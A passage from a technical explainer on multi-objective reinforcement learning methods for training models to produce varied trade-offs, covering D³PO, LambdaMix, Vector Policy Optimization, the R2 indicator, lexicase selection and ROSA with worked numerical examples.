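A network that receives the weighting as an input can still learn to ignore it. In the improved customer example, the balanced reply scores (0.7, 0.7), the accurate reply (1, 0) and the courteous reply (0, 1). A policy that always sends the balanced reply scores 0.7 under every weighting. A perfect policy would switch to the accurate or courteous reply whenever the matching component had more than 70% of the weight, and would average 0.79 if training drew weightings uniformly. Ignoring the weighting therefore lowers the average score by only 0.09, and a policy that has settled on the balanced reply must discover two other behaviours to gain that much.

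*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) reports this collapse in several existing methods. Some of them produced just one or two distinct trade-offs on a simulated walking robot. The paper's method, D³PO, makes two changes to PPO, the algorithm that GRPO simplifies.

Like GRPO, PPO limits what an update can gain from changing an action's probability, typically once the ratio of the new probability to the old one is 20% away from 1. Most methods combine the advantages of all components into one number before applying this limit. One change in D³PO is to apply the limit to each component separately and then take the weighted sum.

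Suppose an action has an advantage of +2 on speed and −2 on energy use, and the two objectives have equal weights. The combined advantage is zero, so the usual method learns nothing from the action. In D³PO, the result depends on the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. At a ratio of 1, neither component has reached its limit, so the two cancel and D³PO also learns nothing. At a ratio of 1.3, the speed component has passed its limit and no longer raises the action's probability, but the energy component still lowers it. This moves the policy back towards its old behaviour.

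Ambadkar and colleagues found that combining advantages early cancels up to 65% of their total size, and that the components pull the network in opposing directions in 36% to 53% of training steps on their continuous-control tasks. But they acknowledge in their analysis that late weighting recovers none of that signal until a limit takes effect. The evidence that late weighting helps comes from their experiments, and part of the benefit may be greater stability.

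The other change rewards the policy for responding to its input. For each weighting w, training also draws a slightly different weighting w′ and adds the penalty

(KL(π_w, π_w′) − α · |w − w′|)²

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and |w − w′| is the sum of the absolute differences between the weights. For w = (0.5, 0.5) and w′ = (0.55, 0.45), that sum is 0.1, so with α = 1 the KL between the policy's behaviour under w and under w′ should be 0.1. If the policy behaves identically under both, the penalty is 0.01. The penalty doesn't measure whether a difference in behaviour is useful, so the policy still has to learn from the rewards that more weight on speed should mean moving faster.

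The team compared D³PO with five earlier methods and gave each method five million steps in each simulated task. The table shows the best result from the earlier methods for each measure. Expected utility is the average weighted score across many weightings. Hypervolumes can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Components | Hypervolume: D³PO | Hypervolume: best earlier | Expected utility: D³PO | Expected utility: best earlier |
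|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 1.35 | 1.20 | 248 | 234 |
| Hopper | 3 | 2.20 | 1.70 | 176 | 162 |
| Ant | 2 | 2.88 | 1.17 | 398 | 216 |
| Ant | 3 | 3.65 | 1.08 | 222 | 136 |
| Humanoid | 2 | 4.03 | 2.08 | 556 | 367 |
| Building | 9 | 7.77 | 6.38 | 3,500 | 3,440 |

The gains are large for the ant and humanoid robots and modest elsewhere. They also depend on the training budget. According to the team, the original PG-MORL and C-MORL experiments used six to eight times as many steps as reported, so methods that train separate policies might close some of the gap with more training.

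Removing either the diversity penalty or late weighting hurt results most on Humanoid. In shorter runs, the full method reached a hypervolume of 3.76, compared with 2.32 without the penalty and 1.50 without late weighting. Both reduced versions collapsed to a single trade-off. On Ant, however, removing the penalty only lowered the hypervolume from 1.91 to 1.86, well within the variation between runs. The penalty seems to prevent collapse and have little effect where collapse would not have occurred. It does not change which trade-offs are optimal, because D³PO still evaluates policies by weighted sums.

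### Blending language models

Training a large language model once per weighting is especially expensive. Rewarded Soups, the method that Rame and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs only one training run per reward component. Every run starts from the same model and maximises a different reward. The developer then averages the resulting parameters:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λ_Nθ_N

Here θ_i is the parameters of the model trained on reward i, and the λ values are non-negative and sum to one. The user can move between trade-offs by changing the λ values, without further training. Each choice of values gives a single model that takes no more compute to run than one of the originals.

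Averaging the models' parameters relies on the blended model scoring at least λ₁R(θ₁) + … + λ_NR(θ_N) on every reward R. This sum is the average score from picking one of the models at random with probabilities λ, as in the previous section. The condition tends to hold when the models start from the same pretrained parameters and stay close to them, and it fails for networks trained from scratch.

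The team tested the method on summarisation with LLaMA-7b, an early open language model, using one reward model for completeness and another for factual accuracy. The blends scored above the straight line between the two specialists' scores. They also roughly matched a series of models trained on different weighted sums. On an inverted form of hypervolume, where lower is better, the blends scored 0.367 against those models' 0.340 on news articles, and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts. These scores are averages over many summaries, so they don't show whether one prompt would yield usefully different summaries as λ changes.

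### Conditioning a language model

Conditional Language Policy (Wang et al., 2024) applied preference conditioning to language models. The method can include the reward weighting as text in the prompt or use it to control a learned combination of parameters.

Putting the weighting in the prompt is convenient but has a weak effect, according to a November 2026 comparison. In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to be both helpful and harmless, then varied the weight on helpfulness from 0 to 1 across 11 values. With the weighting in the prompt, the highest and lowest average helpfulness scores differed by only 0.30, and three of the ten increases in weight made the answers less helpful. This was still the most responsive of their four conditioned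 baselines on that model. Another of the four came from *One Model for All* (2026), which explicitly constrains rewards to correspond to the requested preferences.

Their own method, LambdaMix, makes the weighting harder to ignore by building it into the parameters. It freezes the original model and adds one adapter, a small set of trainable parameters, for each reward component. A training step works as follows:

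1. Draw a weighting, such as (0.7, 0.3).
2. Blend the adapters in those proportions and sample a group of answers from the blended model.
3. Score each answer on every component, and rescale each component by its mean and standard deviation within the group.
4. Combine the rescaled scores with the same weighting, and update the adapters as in GRPO.

This resembles Rewarded Soups, except that the adapters are trained together in blended form. The helpfulness score moved by 1.93 between its extremes, more than six times as far as with prompting, and the hypervolume rose from 0.776 to 0.874. Both uses of the weighting were necessary, since varying only the blend during training, or only the reward weights, shrank the helpfulness range to less than 0.14.

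LambdaMix achieved a higher hypervolume than every conditioned or blended baseline across four models on two tasks. One task was to balance helpfulness with harmlessness, and the other was to balance mathematical accuracy with following format instructions. However, a method that trains specialist adapters and switches between them beat LambdaMix on both tasks with Olmo 3 7B. LambdaMix needed one run and 32,000 sampled answers, whereas blending two specialists took 64,000 answers and training five fixed-weight models took 160,000.

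Even a responsive model controls trade-offs only on average. Karouzos and Aletras give an example in which a user asks about manipulative marketing techniques. With equal weights, LambdaMix's reply scored 5.7 for helpfulness and 5.8 for harmlessness. With all the weight on helpfulness, it scored 8.0 and 7.8. The second reply dominates the first, so asking for balance produced a worse answer on both objectives. Different weightings can also produce identical average scores, as five of one model's 11 did on a task that involved removing personal clues from online comments. Someone who wants varied answers to one prompt therefore cannot assume that 11 weightings will produce 11 useful alternatives.

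Dynamic reward weighting, from Lu and colleagues, adjusts the weights during training, and one version bases the adjustments on growth in hypervolume. The user doesn't supply a weighting with each prompt, and the result is one policy with one trade-off.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

All the methods so far are trained to maximise a score for each setting. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is instead trained to produce each possible object with a probability proportional to its reward. If three molecules have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, a policy that maximises the average reward always produces the first, while a GFlowNet produces them 50%, 45% and 5% of the time. Sampling repeatedly from an optimal GFlowNet is therefore enough to obtain varied objects.

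Jain, Raparthy and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective GFlowNets*, extended the idea to reward vectors. Their network builds a molecule or DNA sequence piece by piece, given a weighting w, and learns to satisfy

probability of x given w ∝ R(x | w)^β

where R(x | w) combines the components of x into one score. A higher β concentrates the samples on the best candidates. Chemists want several candidates even for the same trade-off, because computed scores are imperfect guides to how a drug will behave in the body. Two molecules with identical scores may fail or succeed for different reasons.

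Sampling in proportion to reward also produces answers that no weighted sum would rank first. In the original customer example with equal weights, the accurate reply and the courteous reply each score 0.5, and the balanced reply scores 0.49. The balanced reply would make up about 33% of the samples with β = 1, and still about 7% with β = 96, the highest value the team tried.

In a task of assembling molecules from fragments, with four reward components, the multi-objective GFlowNet had a hypervolume of 0.90 and a diversity score of 0.75. MOReinforce, a conditioned policy that maximises reward, had a hypervolume of zero and a diversity score of 0.01. On DNA sequences, however, MOReinforce achieved the higher hypervolume, 0.629 against 0.517, by repeating the letters GC, while the GFlowNet's sequences were far more varied. Variety lowers performance when one simple pattern scores well on every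 objective, and Jain and colleagues list such problems as a limitation.

Their diversity scores measure differences between the molecules or sequences, which may have the same reward vector. Samples spread across the front mainly because w changes. A follow-up, *Goal-conditioned GFlowNets for Controllable Multi-Objective Molecular Design* (2023), replaces the weighting with a target region of reward space and covers more of the front by sampling from several regions. In both versions, the network generates each candidate separately, so it cannot avoid a trade-off that an earlier sample already covers.

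### How set-level training differs

The table compares fixed-weight training and preference conditioning with set-level training, assuming training succeeds.

| | Fixed-weight training | Preference conditioning | Set-level training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompt | Prompt and a weighting | Prompt |
| Output | One answer per sample | One answer per sample, suited to the weighting | Several answers that the reward judges together |
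| Optimum | Always the best answer under the fixed weighting | The best answer under each weighting | Answers that complement one another across trade-offs |
| Use at test time | Sample repeatedly and keep the best | Supply one known weighting, or try several and compare the results | Generate a set, then select or improve its members |

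## How does Vector Policy Optimization train a model to write several different answers at once?

Vector Policy Optimization (VPO) is a set-level method that extends GRPO. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues published it in May 2026 and revised the paper in November. The model writes three answers in one output, and its reward depends on the best answer's score under each of many random weightings of the reward components. The model isn't given these weightings, so it does best by writing answers that suit different ones.

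### One training step

The multi-answer rollout predates VPO. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained models to consider several possibilities, such as three diagnoses for a patient, in one chain of reasoning and then list them. On that medical task, a list of three diagnoses took 677 tokens on average, compared with 1,191 for three separate samples.

Puri and colleagues reward a list for the number of correct answers on it, and add a format reward that discourages repeats. VPO keeps the list and changes the reward. For each prompt, a training step works as follows:

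1. The model writes eight rollouts, each containing m = 3 numbered answers.
2. The evaluator scores all 24 answers separately, so each has its own reward vector.
3. The algorithm draws K = 100 random weightings and uses the same 100 for all eight rollouts.
4. Under each weighting, it computes the weighted sum for each of a rollout's three answers and keeps the highest.
5. It averages the 100 highest scores to get the rollout's reward.
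6. It compares the eight rewards as in GRPO and gives each rollout one advantage, which applies to every token, including the reasoning before the answers.

A missing or unreadable answer counts as zero on every component. The quantity that steps 3 to 5 estimate is

R(S) = E_w [ max over y in S of w · r(y) ]

Here S is the set of answers in a rollout, r(y) is the reward vector of answer y, w · r(y) is its weighted sum under the weighting w, and E_w is the average over random weightings, all equally likely. With two components, this means picking the first weight at random between 0 and 1 and giving the remainder to the other. The algorithm draws new weightings at every step, so errors in the estimated average tend to cancel out over training. Using many weightings takes little extra compute, because the evaluator scores each answer only once and the rest is multiplication.

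VPO needs no separate penalty for repeats, because a second copy of an answer takes up a slot without raising the reward, R. A near-copy raises R only slightly, whereas it would add its full score if the reward were the sum of the answers' scores. For example, under equal weights, the scores of the near-copies (0.6, 0.6), (0.61, 0.58) and (0.58, 0.61) sum to 1.79, more than the 1.6 for the varied set (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6). But R is only 0.603 for the near-copies, compared with 0.76 for the varied set.

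### Three replies to a customer

The varied set, a version of the earlier customer example, contains an accurate reply a = (1, 0), a courteous reply b = (0, 1) and a balanced reply c = (0.6, 0.6) that is good enough to be supported. If accuracy has weight w and courtesy has weight 1 − w, then a scores w, b scores 1 − w and c always scores 0.6.

| Answers in the set | Best answer under each weighting | R |
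|---|---|---|
| c | c throughout | 0.60 |
| a, c | c up to w = 0.6, then a | 0.68 |
| a, b | b up to w = 0.5, then a | 0.75 |
| a, b, c | b up to w = 0.4, c up to w = 0.6, then a | 0.76 |

For the set {a, b}, the best score is the larger of w and 1 − w. This score is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, so it averages 0.75. Adding c raises the best score only when w is between 0.4 and 0.6, and by at most 0.1, so the average rises by 0.01.

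Now suppose that a group contains four rollouts (four keeps the arithmetic short) and that the estimates of R are exact:

| Answers in the rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.76 | +0.97 |
| a, b, b | 0.75 | +0.82 |
| a, a, c | 0.68 | −0.27 |
| c, c, c | 0.60 | −1.52 |

Training makes the rollout with three balanced replies much less likely, even though c is the best single reply under equal weights. GRPO with equal weights would instead make c more likely and a and b less likely.

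The example also shows why the rollouts in a group should share their weightings. If each rollout had its own single weighting, three copies of a might get w = 0.9 and score 0.9, while {a, b, c} got w = 0.5 and scored 0.6. Even with 100 separate draws per rollout, the estimate for {a, b} would have a standard error of about 0.014, more than the 0.01 that c adds. When the rollouts share their draws, {a, b, c} can never score below {a, b}, because an extra answer never lowers a maximum.

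### What the best sets contain

In Proposition 1, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues describe the sets of answers that maximise R, assuming a finite number of possible answers and treating answers with the same reward vector as one. These sets depend on whether a rollout has room for all the supported answers, meaning those that are the single best under some weighting.

- If there is room, every optimal set contains all the supported answers. It therefore contains a best answer for any weighting, including the target weighting w*.
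- If there is not enough room, every optimal set fills all its slots with different answers, and one more slot would allow a strictly higher reward. At least one optimal set consists entirely of supported answers.

The first part holds because, under any weighting, some supported answer scores at least as high as every other answer. A set that contains all the supported answers therefore gets the highest possible score under every weighting. If a set omits a supported answer, there is at least one weighting under which the missing answer scores strictly higher than every other answer. Small changes in the weights change the scores only slightly, so the same is true under all nearby weightings. Randomly drawn weights fall in that region with positive probability, and the incomplete set can't make up the loss elsewhere, so its average reward is lower.

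By the same argument, an optimal set never has a spare slot while a supported answer is missing, because putting that answer in the slot would raise the reward.

The proof shows that unsupported answers are unnecessary by replacing them one at a time, using the random mixtures of supported answers described earlier. Suppose the set contains a and the unsupported answer (0.49, 0.49), which gives an R of about 0.620. A coin toss between a and b averages (0.5, 0.5), so the proof replaces the unsupported answer with whichever one the coin selects. The result is equally likely to be two copies of a, with R = 0.5, or {a, b}, with R = 0.75, so R averages 0.625. Since this is no lower than the original 0.620, at least one of the two replacements must be no worse than the unsupported answer, and here it is b. This works in general because the average of a maximum is never less than the maximum of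 the averages.

### What the proposition does not promise

All three customer replies are supported, so with m = 3 the best set contains all of them and includes the best reply for every user. With m = 2, the best set is {a, b}, which omits c. A user who gives accuracy and courtesy equal weight then gets a reply that scores 0.5, whereas a policy trained on equal weights would have supplied c, which scores 0.6.

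The gap can persist even when c is the best reply under many weightings. If c improved to (0.7, 0.7), it would be the best reply under 40% of weightings, but {a, b} would still score higher than {a, c}, at 0.75 against 0.745. c enters the best pair only once it scores above about 0.707 on both components. R rewards a good average over all weightings, so when there are too few slots, the best set may leave out the best reply for the target weighting.

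The proposition also concerns the answers within one rollout, not the variety between rollouts. A policy that writes the same optimal set every time is optimal, just as a policy trained on single answers can always give its top answer. If each set has three answers, a user who sampled ten rollouts from such a policy would receive 30 answers, only three of them different. If m = 2 in the customer example, the optimal policy would never produce c, however many rollouts the user sampled.

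An optimal set is also not guaranteed to serve users whose preferences no weighted sum can express. The result does not establish whether training will reach an optimal set, or what a model with limited ability will learn on the way. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues state both limits.

### When several answers or several components are missing

With one answer per rollout, there is nothing to take the maximum over, and the reward becomes

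R({y}) = E[w] · r(y)

The average of uniformly random weightings gives every component the same weight, so VPO with m = 1 is GRPO with equal weights, apart from noise in the estimate. Equal weights may be the wrong objective. On the MuSiQue questions, w* gives 3/7 of the weight to the text of the answer and 1/7 to each of the four citation components, rather than 1/5 to each of the five.

In the reverse case, a task has several answers but only one reward component. Only one weighting is then possible, and R is the score of the best of the m answers. This reward encourages the model to make several attempts, but swapping one answer for another with the same score doesn't change R, however much the two differ in other ways.

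### When one program passes every test

Programming seems suited to VPO because each test can be a reward component, but if some program passes every test, it is the only supported answer. Its reward vector is all ones, and since the weights add up to one, it scores 1 under every weighting. A program that fails a test can at most tie with it, and only when every test it fails has zero weight. Any rollout that contains the perfect program therefore earns the maximum reward of 1.

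Once a rollout contains the perfect program, it earns 1 whether the other two slots hold thoughtful alternatives or are blank. Proposition 1 still applies, but it guarantees only that an optimal set contains the perfect program, so the set doesn't have to be diverse.

Rewarding different partial solutions can help the model learn. For example, suppose there are two tests, and programs p = (1, 0) and q = (0, 1) each pass one. If a group contains only these two programs, GRPO with equal weights gives each a score of 0.5, so every advantage is zero. VPO gives a rollout with three copies of p a reward of 0.5 and a rollout with both programs a reward of 0.75. Training then reinforces the second rollout, which keeps both partial solutions available. Once the model finds a program that passes both tests, including p and q alongside it adds no reward.

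On a hard problem, that point may never come. If the model cannot write the perfect program, several of the partial programs it can write may be supported, in which case a varied set remains worthwhile throughout training.

The same reasoning applies outside programming. A MuSiQue answer can earn full marks on all five components by citing all the right paragraphs and giving the correct text. In the same paper's maze task, however, the team deliberately built in a conflict. Gold lies near one corner and diamonds near another. The step limit is too short to visit both corners before reaching the exit, so even a perfect solver would have to choose between them.

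### Why weaker strategies may survive

Surprisingly, VPO can beat a policy trained on a fixed weighting w*, even when the best answer in a pool is scored under w*. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues suggest that training on a fixed weighting eliminates some strategies too early. Training on w* immediately makes an answer that scores badly under w* less likely, whereas VPO gives that answer credit under the weightings that favour it, so the strategy may last long enough for the model to improve it.

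Suppose w* gives equal weight to accuracy and courtesy. The model can already write the balanced reply c = (0.6, 0.6), but its courteous replies are poor and score (0, 0.8). Under w*, a courteous reply scores 0.4 and c scores 0.6, so GRPO makes the courteous reply less likely whenever the two appear in the same group. Under VPO, a rollout with only balanced replies receives a reward of 0.60, and a rollout that also contains the courteous one receives 0.625, because the courteous reply scores higher than c whenever accuracy has less than a quarter of the weight.

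If the model later learns to put facts into its courteous replies, those replies might reach (0.7, 0.8), which scores 0.75 under w*, well above c. A policy trained on w* from the start might by then write courteous replies too rarely to discover this improvement.

VPO protects only strategies that already win under some weighting. A courteous reply that scored (0, 0.5) would lose to c under every weighting and add nothing to the reward, so VPO would not reinforce it. The team offers this explanation for the result as a conjecture, which could be checked directly by following individual strategies through training.

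### Credit for the whole rollout

VPO gives all three answers in a rollout the same advantage. In the group of four rollouts above, both copies of b in the set a, b, b receive an advantage of +0.82, although one of them contributed nothing. In the set a, a, c, the useful answer c receives the same negative advantage as the redundant copy of a.

*CASI* (2026), a paper on training models that issue several search queries together, points out that sharing one reward in this way still gives a valid estimate of the gradient for the set's expected reward, so the updates are right on average. But the estimate is noisy, because the model can learn that the second b was useless only by comparing many rollouts with and without such repeats.

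Shared credit is arguably justified when the model writes its answers in sequence, because the value of answer b depends on answer a already being in the set, and the reasoning at the start of the rollout may have planned both. Reinforcing the whole output strengthens that plan as well as the answers.

Finer credit also requires a rule for dividing the reward, and reasonable rules give different results. For the full set {a, b, c}, one rule credits each answer with the amount R falls when that answer is removed, which gives a and b 0.08 each and c only 0.01. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages an answer's contribution over all the orders in which the set could have been assembled. It gives a and b about 0.248 each and c about 0.263. So c has the least credit under the first rule and the most under the second, because it is a strong answer on its own but nearly redundant once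 a and b are present.

*CASI* adjusts each query's advantage using the Shapley value, which it calculates by evaluating different subsets of the generated queries while keeping the queries and their results fixed. In five training runs, the resulting policies produced better sets on held-out data than policies trained with one shared reward. This is some evidence that VPO could also benefit from finer-grained credit, although the task was quite different. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues mention a simpler option, crediting each answer according to the weightings under which it scores highest. In the full set, a and b would each score highest under 40% of the weightings, and c under 20%. ROSA, a related method published at about the same time, assigns credit to individual answers but samples them independently.

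### The R2 indicator

The formula for R(S) comes from multi-objective optimisation, where researchers wanted a single number to measure how well the set of solutions returned by a search algorithm covers the Pareto front. One such measure is the R2 indicator. *On the Properties of the R2 Indicator* (Brockhoff, Wagner and Trautmann, 2012) defines it using the average, over many utility functions, of the best utility that any member of the set achieves. The utility functions can be weighted sums, as in VPO, but the paper uses Chebyshev scores, as is more usual, and these can also reward unsupported answers.

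In *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities*, Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2023) prove that, for every score of this type, including R(S), adding an answer never lowers the score, and an answer never adds more to a set than to a smaller set inside it. For example, adding a to {b} raises R by 0.25, but adding a to {b, c} raises it by only 0.08.

Because of these diminishing returns, a simple greedy procedure works fairly well. It starts with the best single answer and keeps adding whichever answer helps most, and it always reaches at least 63% of the best possible score for a set of that size. With two slots in the customer example, it picks c and then a, which score 0.68 together, while the best pair, a and b, scores 0.75. VPO instead rewards the model only when the set is complete, so the model can learn to begin with a and add b, even though c is the best single answer.

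Tu and colleagues also explain that the distribution of the weightings determines which trade-offs matter. A developer who knows something about the users can choose the distribution to suit them. For example, if the users' weight on accuracy always lay between 0.3 and 0.7, and VPO drew its weightings only from that range, {a, c} would score 0.6125 and {a, b} would score 0.60, so the best pair would include the balanced reply.

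The scale of the reward components matters for a similar reason. Suppose the evaluator scored accuracy from 0 to 10 but still scored courtesy from 0 to 1. The three replies would then score (10, 0), (0, 1) and (6, 0.6), and the courteous reply would win under about 6% of weightings instead of 40%. The reward components in VPO's main experiments all lie between 0 and 1, which avoids the most obvious form of this problem. A developer who combined the raw outputs of several reward models would need to rescale them first.

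*R2 v2* (2024) points out another weakness of using a finite number of weightings. With a fixed list of K weightings, at most K solutions can affect the score, so a new Pareto-optimal solution may not improve it. This is a minor concern for VPO because a rollout has only three answers, and an answer that isn't the best under any of one step's 100 weightings may be the best under one of the next step's.

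### Lexicase selection and DALex

VPO also draws on evolutionary computing, where a program improves a population of candidates by repeatedly choosing parents and altering them. Choosing parents by average error tends to eliminate specialists, which do very well on a few test cases and badly on the rest. Lexicase selection avoids averaging by comparing candidates on one test case at a time. For each parent, it puts the test cases in a new random order, keeps only the candidates with the lowest error on the first case, then keeps the best of those on the second, and continues until one candidate remains. If several remain after the last case, it picks one at random.

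*A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection* (La Cava, Helmuth and colleagues, 2017) calculates each candidate's chance of selection in a small example, comparing lexicase selection with a tournament that draws two candidates and keeps the one with the lower average error.

| Program | Errors on the four cases | Average error | Chosen by lexicase | Chosen by tournament |
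|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 4, 2 | 2.5 | 25% | 28% |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 2.5 | 0% | 28% |
| 3 | 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2.75 | 33% | 12% |
| 4 | 0, 2, 5, 5 | 3.0 | 21% | 4% |
| 5 | 0, 3, 5, 2 | 2.5 | 21% | 28% |

Program 4 has the worst average error, but lexicase selection picks it about a fifth of the time because it makes no error on the first case. Lexicase selection never picks Program 2, even though it has one of the best averages. Program 2 ties for the lowest error on the second case, but whichever case comes next, one of the programs it tied with does better. La Cava and colleagues prove that lexicase selection picks only candidates that are Pareto-optimal and have the lowest error in the population on at least one case. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since Program 2 meets both and is never picked.

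With weights of 0.27, 0.33, 0.2 and 0.2 on the four cases, Program 2 has the lowest weighted error, at 2.33, while every other program's is at least 2.39. It is therefore a supported answer, and a rollout with enough slots would have to include it to maximise R. Lexicase selection favours specialists over compromises more strongly than VPO does.

Ni, Ding and Spector (2024) connect the two approaches in *DALex*, which replaces lexicase selection's sequence of filters with a weighted sum of errors, using new random weights for every parent. They argue that adding up the errors is harmful only when it is done once, with one set of weights, because that discards most of the information. Different weights favour different candidates, so repeating the sum with new random weights preserves variety. VPO applies this idea to training the model that writes the candidates, whereas lexicase selection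 and DALex choose among programs that already exist.

A setting in DALex, which Ni and colleagues call particularity pressure, controls how uneven the weights are. At high pressure, if the cases are ranked by weight, each has far more weight than the next. In the limit, DALex becomes lexicase selection, and a pressure of 20 was enough to reproduce lexicase selection's behaviour in their experiments. VPO's uniformly sampled weights are much more even, with a spread equivalent to a DALex pressure of roughly 1.3.

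This matters when there are many tests, and a training problem in the team's programming experiments could have up to 32. Suppose one program passes 20 of the 32 tests, and another, the specialist, passes only one test, which the first program fails. The specialist has the higher weighted sum only if its one test has more weight than the other 20 combined. For uniformly random weightings, the probability of this is 1 in 2^20, about one in a million. If no other program passes that test, lexicase selection would pick the specialist at least once in every 32 selections on average, because the specialist is chosen whenever its test comes first.

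A second program that passed ten of the tests the first one fails would do better, but it would still win under only about 3% of weightings. So on problems with many tests, VPO mostly rewards a mix of programs with similar overall quality. The one-test specialist is supported, and by Proposition 1 a large enough optimal set must include it. But with 100 weightings per step, the model would almost never receive a reward for writing it.

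## Can independently sampled answers learn to specialise?

In VPO, the model writes its answers in one output, so it can condition each one on those before it and make them complement one another. People more often sample a model by sending the same prompt several times, which makes the answers independent draws from one probability distribution. Training can then change only how often each kind of answer appears. Even if it spreads the policy's probability across several kinds, chance determines whether a set contains different ones.

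### The best of k answers under one reward

The simplest set-level objective for independent answers is max@k, which uses the best@k metric as the training reward:

J(π) = E[max(r(y₁), …, r(y_k))]

Here the policy π draws each of the answers y₁ to y_k independently, and r is one fixed reward. Always giving the top answer is optimal for the maximum score, just as it is for the average, because no set can score more than the best possible answer. In the customer example under equal weights, a policy that always sends the balanced reply gets 0.6 every time, whereas a policy that mixes in the others will sometimes draw a set without it and get only 0.5. If several answers tie for the highest score, any mixture of them is optimal, including always giving the same one.

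Max@k does change the pace of training. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) analyses a choice between an answer worth 1 and an answer worth 0. If the policy picks the better answer with probability p, the objective is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When k = 1, raising p by one percentage point always adds 0.01. When k = 4, the same step adds about 0.03 at p = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 at p = 0.9. The policy therefore has a strong incentive to raise p while good answers are rare and almost no incentive once they are common, so it keeps its weaker answers for longer.

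This may be why max@k kept much more variety than GRPO in the maze task that Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues designed. The average distance between two answers' reward vectors was 0.003 after GRPO, 0.671 after max@k and 1.006 after VPO.

Independent sampling also makes it easy to credit each answer with the amount the set's score would fall without it, a rule called leave-one-out. Suppose the set's score is that of its best answer. If four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, the first gets a credit of 0.3 and the others get zero. If two answers tie for best at 0.9, no answer gets credit, because removing any one of them leaves the set's score unchanged. The updates are still right on average, because the best score without an answer does not depend on that answer.

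### Uncertain rewards change the optimum

Suppose a gambler knows that one of two slot machines pays on every pull and the other never pays. There is a 75% chance that the right-hand machine is the one that pays. With one pull, the right-hand machine is the better choice. With two pulls, trying the same machine twice is pointless, because a machine that fails once will fail again.

A policy that draws its two pulls independently cannot plan to try one machine and then the other. If it picks the right-hand machine with probability p, its chance of winning is

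0.75 × (1 − (1 − p)²) + 0.25 × (1 − p²)

The policy's chance of winning is highest at p = 0.75, where it is 81%, compared with 75% if the policy always picks the right-hand machine. With three pulls, the best p falls to about 0.63, and the chance of winning rises to 90%.

This example comes from Nishimori and colleagues' paper on ReMax, an objective that some of them first proposed in a 2022 preprint. ReMax is max@k with the reward drawn at random from the policy's beliefs about it. It needs both the random reward and the repeated attempts to favour varied answers, because only the average reward matters with one attempt, and one answer is enough when the reward is known.

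ReMax also responds to the size of the uncertainty. Suppose a safe option always pays 2, and a risky one pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. As before, pulling the risky option twice gives the same result both times. The risky option pays only 1 on average, but with two attempts the best policy picks it 31% of the time. If it instead paid 2 half the time and otherwise nothing, its average would be the same, but the best policy would never pick it because it could not beat the safe option.

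Nishimori and colleagues use this variety to help an agent explore video games, where it must try unfamiliar actions to learn what they are worth. An agent usually cannot return to the same moment in a game and try again. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) explains that the algorithm therefore has to imitate the extra attempts with learned estimates, whereas a language model can answer the same prompt again. In Craftax, an open-ended survival game, the ReMax agent reached 11.87% of the maximum reward without a bonus for random behaviour, compared with 11.66% for PPO with the usual bonus and 9.31% for PPO alone.

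### ROSA

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to language models, where the variety is itself the goal. They argue that a model should give varied answers when it is uncertain what the user wants or when its reward model may be wrong. Their method is called ROSA, for Randomized Objectives, Set Actions, and its main version maximises

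J(π) = E_R [ E[max(R(y₁), …, R(y_n))] ]

R is a reward function, meaning a rule for scoring answers, drawn at random from a list or a distribution that the developer supplies. It could be one reward component, a weighted sum under a random weighting, or the verdict of one judge on a panel. A training step works as follows:

1. The policy draws n answers independently.
2. Each reward function scores every answer.
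3. Under each reward function, every answer gets its leave-one-out credit.
4. The algorithm averages an answer's credits, counting each reward function in proportion to its probability, and updates the policy.

VPO's random weightings can serve as the reward functions. Suppose the policy draws the accurate reply once and the courteous reply twice. The accurate reply gets a credit of 0.25, because the set's score would fall from 0.75 to 0.5 without it. Each copy of the courteous reply gets zero, because the other copy would remain if it were removed. Removing both copies would also lower the score by 0.25, but the courteous reply gets its credit in groups where it appears only once. VPO would instead give all three replies the same advantage.

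### Why equal shares are optimal

Take m equally likely reward functions, each of which gives 1 to a different answer and 0 to everything else. Rewards of this kind are known as one-hot. If the policy gives answer i with probability p_i, at least one of n draws is answer i with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)^n. The objective is the average of these chances:

J = (1/m) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

Adding a little probability to answer i raises J at the rate (n/m)(1 − p_i)^(n−1). For n ≥ 2, this rate falls as p_i grows, so shifting a little probability from a more common answer to a rarer one raises J. J is therefore highest only when every answer has probability 1/m. For n = 1, the rate is 1/m for every answer, so every way of sharing the probability among them gives the same J.

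In this case variety does not reduce the average reward of a single draw, which is 1/m both for the uniform policy and for a policy that always gives the same one of these answers.

The result relies on the reward functions favouring different answers. As with VPO, a program that passes every test removes the need for variety.

Any n from 2 upwards gives the same optimum, but n affects how quickly training reaches it. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that the objective curves most sharply around the optimum when n is about twice the number of reward functions, and they suggest keeping n below that. In much larger sets, most answers duplicate several others and earn no credit.

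ROSA's softmax variant keeps more of the training signal by replacing the maximum with an average that gives higher scores more weight. A set of four answers scores 0, 0.48, 0.73, 0.89 or 1 when zero, one, two, three or four of them succeed, respectively. With the maximum, the set scores 1 as soon as one answer succeeds. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that equal shares are still optimal for any score that rises with each extra success, but by less than with the one before.

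### When some rewards are more likely than others

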